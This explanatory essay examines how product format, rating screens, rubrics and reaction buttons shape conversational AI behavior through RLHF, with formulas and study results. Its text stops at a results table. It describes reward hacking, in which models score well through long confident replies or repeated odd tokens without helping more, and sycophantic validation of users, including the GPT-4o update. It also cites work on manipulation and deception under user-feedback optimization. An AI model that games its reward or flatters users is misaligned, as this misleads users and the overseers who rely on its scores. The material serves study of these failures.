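# How Interaction Format Shapes the Behavior of Conversational AI

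## How a product's format can reach a model's behavior

Interaction format is the set of product choices that structure an exchange between a person and a conversational AI model: how long replies are, how turns form threads, who can see them, which channel they appear in, and which reactions a user can leave. The model is a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Product teams choose the format, often without changing the model.

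ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, contains many such choices. By late October 2026, users could type or speak to it, and some US subscribers could text an always-on agent inside it through iMessage as part of a beta, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Temporary chats ignore stored memories unless the user asks otherwise, and a project can keep its memory separate from other conversations. Users can mark a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They could once include other people in a conversation too, but nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, when OpenAI began retiring the feature (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*).

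Since 7 October, ChatGPT has been able to answer with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons or a working calculator, and it can select among these automatically. The product team still decides which elements are available, but the one that appears in a given reply now depends partly on the model, so the reply's format is partly a result of the model's behavior.

Format is an alignment variable if changing it changes whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, while the model's underlying abilities stay the same. Suppose a model can recognize that two medicines interact badly, and it includes the warning in a long reply but omits it under a two-sentence limit. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but only the long reply does what the user needed. A font that makes the warning harder to read would be a usability problem but not an alignment variable in this sense, because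 it would not change the model's behavior.

Model-level alignment concerns whether a system's behavior reflects specified goals or values. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in conversations with AI, adds a second level, which concerns whether the exchange continues to fit the user's goals, the task and the norms of the situation. It counts formatting, timing and tone as part of the system's behavior. On this view, two products could run the same model but differ in how well aligned they are.

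Developers and users can want different things, though. Some developers publish what they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, values such documents because they make it possible to compare what a model does with what its designers intended. Users publish no such document, so their intentions have to be inferred from what they type and press, which the format constrains.

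### The training loop

Format can affect a model before deployment, because developers train models on human judgments, which people give through an interface. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that a second model, trained to predict human judgments, scores highly. Developers also train the model in other ways. They first teach it to follow instructions by having it imitate examples, and they train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert describes training on human preferences as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to write down, so one would expect format to matter most there.

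The loop begins when the developer takes a prompt from a dataset and samples two or more replies from the current model. People then judge the replies through a feedback interface, which is the screen, question or button they use to record an opinion. Usually, a rater sees two replies and picks the better one. The chosen reply may not be good or even correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other one.

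Next the developer trains a reward model on the recorded judgments so that it can score new replies. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply together. The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that generates the replies. The policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Later recipes have more stages and often repeat these steps.

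The reward model needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula.

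The formula discards information about how strongly each rater feels. A 55% preference for A produces the same gap whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 55% of raters love A and the rest cannot stand it. The record of a choice also omits the reason for it, so A's score goes up whether A won because it was more accurate or because the screen cut B off halfway down.

### From a small preference to a strong habit

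A policy trained only to maximize reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old models give to the new model's own replies. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

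$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new probability of a reply $y$ is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves in a few lines that this new policy, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, is the unique best one. The proof rewrites the objective as $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi_{\text{new}}$.

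*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Here is an invented example that combines the two formulas. Two replies to a question have the same content, but one opens with a one-line summary in bold, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.20. Suppose half of the model's replies had such a summary before training, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a summary by $\exp(0.20/0.1)$, roughly 7.4. Odds of 1 to 1 become 7.4 to 1, so about 88% of replies now have a summary.

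So a slight preference has become a habit, even though 45% of the judgments went the other way. The amount of amplification depends on $\beta$. The table gives the share of replies with the feature after training, again starting from half.

| Raters choosing the reply with the feature | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

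With $\beta$ at 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split, and lower values exaggerate it. The result also depends on how common the feature was before training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a feature that raters favor 55% of the time would go from 10% of replies to about 45%.

The arithmetic generously assumes that the feature receives the same bonus on every prompt, that replies with it are otherwise no better or worse than replies without it, and that the optimizer reaches the optimum, which a real training run may not do. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. The effect still occurs there because the method is derived from the same two formulas.

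### When a higher score is not a better reply

Whether 88% is too much depends on why raters chose the summary. The model has learned something useful if the summary helps readers find the answer, though perhaps too thoroughly for the people who disliked it. But if raters were skimming and chose the summary only because its bold line seemed diligent, the model has learned to add a sign of effort that may not help readers.

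The second case is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through behavior that does not serve the purpose the score stood for. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding replies that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because of a quirk in the reward model. Optimizing such a stand-in typically improves results on the real goal for a while and then worsens them. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A reward-hacking model may score well on new prompts too, but the score measures the wrong thing. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

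Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user when correction or criticism is called for. A model that calls a correct proof correct is not being sycophantic, so identifying sycophancy requires a standard other than whether the user is pleased. Preference data can encourage sycophancy by giving too much weight to supportive or confident replies and too little to accurate ones. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, is a well-known example of the behavior. Someone who didn't write the prompt has less reason to enjoy the flattery, and Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, also raises the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should be the one who judges the replies.

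Sycophancy and reward hacking overlap, but sycophancy is a way of behaving towards a user, while reward hacking involves a mismatch between a score and its purpose. Flattery is both when it wins users' approval and the developer rewards that approval as a stand-in for helpfulness.

### Three routes from format to behavior

**Format changes the feedback people give.** *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that feedback data depends critically on how people see a model's behavior and how the interface lets them respond, and that alignment research often treats both as implementation details. Lambert observes that users may also think a model is less intelligent if it answers too fast.

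Format also determines whose judgments get recorded. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. If a user gives a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers or from developers who use its programming interface (API). In the Playground, a page where developers try out models, OpenAI shows a thumbs-down button only if the organization's account owner has enabled it. Feedback from OpenAI's products is therefore likely to overrepresent consumers, especially those who tend to press rating buttons. A habit learned from those judgments would be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it would be present wherever OpenAI deploys that model, including for developers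 who never rated anything.

Developers sometimes train a model for a format on purpose. When group chats were new, OpenAI taught ChatGPT when to respond in them, when to stay quiet and how to react with emojis, according to *Group chats in ChatGPT*. To show that a feedback interface changes a model by accident, a researcher would need something closer to a controlled comparison, in which two copies of the same starting model are trained in the same way on judgments collected through two different interfaces.

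**Format changes the context a deployed model reads.** This requires no training. How likely a model is to give a particular reply depends on its input, which usually contains much more than the latest message. The input can include earlier turns, stored facts about the user, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before the conversation. The same model can therefore receive very different inputs for the same question in a temporary chat without personalization and in an ordinary chat with years of memories. In 2023, some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and many people blamed RLHF. Lambert thinks the deployment settings, such as the system prompt, were also involved.

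The model's input is the easiest route to test, since a researcher can keep the model fixed, change one part of the input and compare the replies. It is also the easiest to reverse, because removing memories or earlier turns from the input removes their influence on the next reply.

**Format may change users, whose behavior then affects the other two routes.** *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the usual chatbot design, in which one voice answers every question, leads people to hand over more of their thinking, narrows their political beliefs and flattens cultural differences. The paper is a narrative review that argues for research, so these claims are better read as hypotheses about people than as measured effects on models. If a format does change what people believe or expect, they will write different prompts and approve of different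 replies.

The interface can shape what users write more directly. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding tool, that proposes the user's next message and lets the user put it in the message box with one key press. Users' choices can also shape the interface. In September the company changed the default permission for new connections to health data so that ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time. It said it made the change because more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen that setting under the earlier design.

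The RLHF objective above has no term for these effects. It draws each prompt from a fixed dataset and scores each reply separately, so it cannot account for how a reply changes the user or their next question. Detecting such a change would require following both people and models over time, and separating the format's effect on people from other influences in their lives.

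## Rating screens and the preferences they record

Raters may give feedback by scoring a single reply, say from 1 to 7, picking the better of two replies, or ranking several. People often give conflicting answers across these formats, so the choice of rating screen affects what the reward model learns.

### Scores, choices and rankings

Developers mostly train on comparisons, partly because scoring is hard. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two replies is more accurate. Comparisons also fit directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. However, another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a rater may pick a longer reply because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

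Some screens let raters record how strongly they prefer one reply. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a clear preference for one reply to a clear preference for the other. Developers often reduce these answers to a win or loss before training the reward model, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Developers can also build comparisons from scores. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, pairs the highest-scoring reply to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

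Ranking several replies at once saves time. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine replies to a prompt, and OpenAI converted each ranking into pairs. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so OpenAI kept them together during training to reduce overfitting, according to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*.

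A ranking also prevents a kind of inconsistency that separate comparisons allow. Someone might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its brevity, and C over A for its tone. An ordered list can't represent this cycle, and neither can reward scores, since $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$ is impossible. With separate comparisons, the developer can see the cycle in the data before the reward model removes it, whereas a ranking screen makes the rater resolve it, so it never appears in the data.

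A rater can score one reply higher than another and still choose the other in a direct comparison, without making a mistake. Suppose the rater cares about accuracy and readability, and gives them equal weight when scoring a reply by itself. When two replies are side by side, a factual error in one stands out, and the rater gives accuracy three quarters of the weight.

| | Accuracy | Readability | Scored alone | Weighed side by side |
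|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Reply B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

Raters give B the higher score but choose A when they compare the two. A reward model trained on the scores would learn to favor readable replies with errors, while one trained on the choices would learn the opposite preference.

Rounding produces a milder conflict between scores and direct comparisons. A rater who privately values two replies at 5.6 and 6.4 would give both a 6 on a whole-number scale, but would pick the second in a direct comparison.

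### How often the two methods disagreed

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured the conflict between scores and direct comparisons, using replies from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that period. Annotators scored individual replies from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as a permitted answer. The researchers then turned the scores into implied choices and checked whether these matched the direct ones. They repeated this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as the annotator.

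| Scores and direct choices | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Gave a tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's scores and direct comparisons disagreed 59.4% of the time. Most of these disagreements involved ties, which were more common with scores (41% of pairs) than with direct comparisons (31%). People gave a large share of replies the top score of 7, and two replies with a 7 count as tied however much they differ. Reversals were rarer, but when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

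People also disagree when they use the same screen, so the screen doesn't explain all of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's direct choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Applying that rule to the table above gives about 63% agreement between scores and choices. The comparison is rough, since a majority of three is steadier than a single label, but it suggests that much of the 59% could be ordinary disagreement between people.

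Their test of trained reward models is better evidence that the method matters. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its direct choices, then had each pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new prompts. People compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges made direct choices, the model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores instead, that lead of about six points disappeared, with gains of 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of judgment could easily overestimate how much a model has improved.

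Ties cause a further loss of data. The usual training objective for comparisons can't use "equal" ratings, so the researchers removed them. This excluded 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons from the reward model's training data.

Later work has not settled on one method. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studies language models as judges, notes that scoring replies separately makes subtle differences hard to detect. Comparing replies directly makes these differences easier to detect, but judges are then more likely to favor a reply for its position or length. They can also form circular preferences, or change their ordering of two replies when the other options change. Human judges may not show the same biases to the same degree.

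### Changing the display and the question

Rating screens that collect the same kind of answer can differ in how much they help the rater reach it. In DxHF, an experimental interface, raters still make the usual choice between two replies, but a language model first breaks each reply into separate factual claims. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the prompt, draws links between similar claims in the two replies, and labels the links with keywords. Raters can reorder the claims or go back to the full text before they choose.

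*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and Weinkauf, 2025) tested an interface that splits replies into lists of claims. In a study with 160 participants, the interface improved the accuracy of people's choices by an average of 5%, judged against a known answer, and added 18 seconds to the average judgment. A technical evaluation suggested that splitting replies into claims helps most when the rater is unsure. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the time depends on what else the raters could do with it, such as judging more pairs. The method also relies on a model to extract the claims, and if that model drops a crucial qualification, every rater who trusts the list will miss it. The list contains little of a reply's tone or organization, so it probably suits factual questions better than requests for comfort.

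Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went further and tried to change the rule people use to judge. Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a simple driving game on a grid, in which a vehicle loses points for each move, collects rewards and heads for a goal. The researchers taught everyone the scoring beforehand, but participants could still differ in how they used it to choose between two clips.

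There are at least two sensible rules. One, which the paper calls partial return, adds up the rewards within each clip. The other, called regret, measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. In one clip the vehicle makes two moves away from the goal and collects a coin each time, for a total of 0. In the other it makes two moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −2. The first clip wins on partial return. But the detour leaves the vehicle four moves further from the goal than the direct route does, which loses 4 points, and the two coins make up for only 2 of them. The detour therefore has a regret of 2, while the direct route has a regret of 0.

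An algorithm that assumes one rule will misinterpret the choices of people who follow the other. The researchers tried three ways to get people to follow a chosen rule. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question.

| Change | People in each group | Did judgments move toward the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Yes, for both rules |
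| Teach the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes for partial return, no for regret |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes for partial return; a small, statistically insignificant shift for regret |

Displaying the number worked even though nobody told participants to use it. But displaying it isn't practical, because calculating the number requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Teaching people the rule is practical, but the failure in the second game suggests a limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired after learning to calculate regret and then a new game, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating.

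Rewording the question is the easiest change to make. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had little effect, perhaps because people already leaned that way. In a further experiment with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They tested the decision-making question again and a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither significantly shifted people in the intended direction, but the new question significantly moved them towards a rule the researchers had not intended. A product team that rewrites the text above a rating button could also move people towards an unintended rule without noticing, since it would have no known scoring system to check the answers against.

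The researchers also trained reward functions on the collected judgments. In most cases, judgments from the altered screens led to better driving than those from the control group. The clearest exception was the group that had learned the partial-return rule. They followed the rule closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly, which the paper attributes to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from that type of judgment. Getting people to match an algorithm's assumptions does not guarantee a better result if those assumptions make the learning problem harder.

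The experiments used small driving games, and most groups had only nine or ten people. In most chat training the rater judges a single reply rather than a sequence of moves, so the two rules have no chance to lead to different preferences. In longer conversations they could. For example, a tutor who gives the answer immediately produces a better outcome for that turn, but asking a guiding question may be the better decision. Applying the result to chat is an inference, but the experiments show that a sentence on the screen can change the preferences recorded by people with the same knowledge of what is good.

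### People who know they are training an AI

Raters may also answer differently depending on how they think their answers will be used. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Of these participants, 110 were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and saw a webcam icon as a reminder. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

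People who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, but treated fair offers the same way. Rejecting a $3 offer put at most 15 cents at risk, because participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. This was still a real cost, and people in a second experiment paid it even when only strangers would meet the AI.

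*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five studies, also shows that people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behavior in a later session, even though the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer be used for training. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three more experiments, which examined whether the change was a calculated strategy. This time the AI was going to respond to proposals, so a selfish participant could teach it to accept bad offers and profit later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following an intuition about fairness more than calculating their own advantage.

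Whether a developer should regard this as contamination depends on what they want to learn. The answers people give when they know they are teaching an AI may be more relevant to how they think an AI should behave, but they are misleading as predictions of what the same people will enjoy or accept in ordinary use. A chat rater could similarly prefer a blunt correction when training the model and a gentler one for themselves. The ultimatum game can't show how often that happens, but it does make it plausible that the notice beside a feedback button ("your answers help train our models") influences what people record.

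### Whether raters reward flattery

A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters like replies that agree with them, and models learn to agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters do like such replies, using three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare replies, usually from two different models. Community Alignment, which was designed to record diverse values, contains choices among four replies by annotators in five countries.

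The researchers used a language model to identify the claims in each user's message, judge whether they were valid, and rate every reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels matched human judgments about 92% of the time in two checks. For each dataset, the researchers then calculated a gap, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column below excludes pairs whose replies were equally agreeable.

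| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

People preferred agreeable replies, but only slightly. Some of the larger gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, at more than 14 points, occurred when the user made a valid factual claim, so agreeing was correct. Raters who cared only about accuracy would also produce that pattern, while raters who simply rewarded flattery should prefer agreement at least as strongly when the user is wrong.

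The datasets differ when users make invalid claims about morality or relationships, with a gap of +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large Arena gap fits the flattery explanation, but a general human taste for flattery should appear in all three datasets, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable replies. Raising the stakes also moved the gap in different directions, from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This evidence weakens the claim that raters reward flattery as a rule, though some may do so in some situations.

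The protocol may explain these differences, but the datasets also differ in who the raters were, what the prompts were about and which models wrote the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an annotator on a project about values may think harder about what a good reply would be, whereas an Arena visitor picks whichever reply they personally like. But a visitor who asks Chatbot Arena about a real quarrel also has a stake in being right, which a paid annotator may not have. And if one model in an Arena pair is both more capable and more agreeable, visitors may choose it for its capability. To separate these influences, researchers would have to show the same replies to randomly assigned groups from one pool of raters and change only the instructions or the screen.

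A small preference can still matter after training. In the previous section's arithmetic, if half of the replies start out agreeable and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 59% preference for agreeable replies would raise their share to about 97%. Even Community Alignment's 52% would raise it to roughly 73%. That calculation assumes the same bonus for agreement on every prompt, which the breakdown by type of claim contradicts. A reward model that can tell valid claims from invalid ones can learn to reward agreement only where raters did, but one that can't may learn from thousands of correct agreements to reward agreement itself. The researchers warn of this and recommend balancing the data across types of claims before training. They did not train a model on the human preferences they examined, so the size of the effect on behavior is unknown.

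### Rubrics for automated judges

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against written criteria, called a rubric. The rubric takes the place of the question on the rating screen. This makes controlled experiments much easier, because a researcher can change the criteria without changing the raters or the prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran such an experiment with 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write a rubric for each value. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views and penalized those that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."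 For each value, the researchers also prepared a rubric that prioritized its conceptual opposite.

They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for 1,000 steps under the different rubrics. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of replies to each prompt and has the judge score them. It converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

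where $\mu$ is the group's average score, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely.

Although the judge gives absolute scores, the model learns only from relative ones. If four replies score 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last has practically the same advantage as it would with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 8. A judge's slight preference for validation can therefore have a strong influence whenever the judge rates the replies as otherwise equal.

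Models trained with the value-promoting rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposing rubrics. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. The average difference of 2.95 percentage points is modest, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500.

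This comes close to a controlled comparison of two feedback interfaces, since only the criteria for judgment differed. But it doesn't show how much sycophancy real rubrics cause, because the researchers searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies. When they tried 20 random values instead, the differences went in both directions. They also used only one small model. In the same paper, user profiles placed in a model's context had a larger effect than the rubrics, without any training.

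### Feedback from people in the middle of a task

Paid raters and automated judges give an opinion whenever the developer asks for one, but ordinary users are usually trying to get something done, and most say nothing about the replies they receive. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and much of it was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

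To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work. The researchers grouped the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Common ground:** The model loses track of the goal, and the user starts a new chat or does the work alone.
- **Verifiability:** Checking whether the model has made something up takes effort, so users skim the reply and move on.
- **Communication:** Users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the model doesn't ask.
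- **Informativeness:** The model does too much or too little, and the user responds with a bare request to try again.

Some of the less experienced participants didn't realize that they could give feedback in the first place. One said that ChatGPT had never asked.

How users react to a poor response affects which failures a developer hears about. A user who gives up and fixes the text by hand leaves no complaint, and the conversation may look like a success. Someone who repeats the request shows that they are dissatisfied but not why. If a developer trains on the feedback that does arrive, problems that are easy to describe will be better represented than harder ones.

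The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that makes comments easier to give without altering the underlying model, GPT-4o. Users can highlight a passage as good or bad and comment on it, as in a shared document. They can undo a turn, compare two versions side by side, ask the model to explain how it interpreted their instructions, or reuse common instructions with one click. When they can't say what is wrong, they can open a "huddle", a side panel where the model asks short questions until the complaint is specific. The interface can also suggest improvements to a message before the user sends it.

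Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message that evaluated or corrected a reply.

| Average per participant | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback that said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% (difference not significant) |
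| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Rating of own productivity (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Rating of the finished text (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The interface led to longer comments that gave a model more to act on. Some of the added length may come from the highlighted passage that FeedbackGPT attached to each comment. Participants did not write significantly more clearly, and they didn't feel more productive or prefer the finished text. Several said they had more control but had to think harder. The study had few participants, from technology companies and universities, and covered only writing tasks.

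Sharma and colleagues suggest using such comments for training, for example by pairing the version of a reply before a correction with the version after it. That would give a reward model much more information than a thumbs down on a whole conversation, because the comment identifies the passage and often the reason. But nobody in the study trained a model this way. Although the participants had agreed in advance to put in the time, nine of the 20 felt that the burden of providing the right feedback was on them. In a public product, the most detailed comments would probably come from the users most willing to do that work, and their tastes may differ from other users'.

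## Reaction buttons as training rewards

Most users never comment on a reply, but some tap a heart or a thumb. A reaction metric is a count or rate of these reactions, which a popular product collects constantly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several reasons a developer might train on this data: it is free, satisfied users are good for business, and a model could adapt to individual tastes.

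A better argument for reaction buttons than convenience is that users know what they wanted, whereas paid raters apply the developer's guidelines to someone else's request. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Working at Meta, they trained a chatbot on heart reactions and tested it on the public.

### From a heart to a reward

In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. To decide which reaction to train on, the researchers checked how well each one on a user's first day predicted whether that user would still be active between days 8 and 14. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis adjusted for factors such as the number of first-day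 prompts, but these are still correlations. Someone who already enjoys chatbots may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A random sample would therefore contain few hearts, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers instead built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They trained a small Llama 3 model on it to estimate the probability of a heart from up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, and the reply.

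Because of the resampling, the raw score is much higher than the real probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the product, the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training set they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The resampling has multiplied the odds by 999/9 = 111, so to turn a raw score $s$ into a real probability $p$, one has to divide by the same factor:

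$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A raw score of 10% therefore means a real chance of about 0.1%, which is average for the product, and a score of 50% means only about 0.9%. This assumes that the scores match the frequencies in the training set and that the resampling chose messages at random within each group, those with hearts and those without. The correction doesn't change how replies rank, so a developer who only wants to rank them can ignore it.

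When Han and colleagues tested the reward model on later conversations, it scored messages with a heart higher than messages without one about 85% of the time. The scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). However, the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

Hearts also lack the comparison that a rating screen provides. A heart applies to one reply, and nobody knows whether the user would have liked a different one more. To see how much this matters, the researchers took a public dataset of paired comparisons, removed one reply from each pair, labeled the remaining replies as good or bad, and trained a reward model on them. This model was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on the full pairs at picking the better of two replies, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging,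 but the raters in that dataset had judged every pair, whereas chatbot users choose when to react.

### What the live test measured

Before training a chatbot on the heart score, the researchers checked whether the score could predict how often users gave hearts. They took ten earlier models that Meta had already tested on users, scored each model's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in how often users gave hearts. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 0.99, but even the low end would help a developer predict whether a new model will get more hearts. None of the ten had been trained directly for hearts, though, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

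The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward, based on annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on hearts. During training, the model produced four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, subject to a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions in an A/B test. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

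| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
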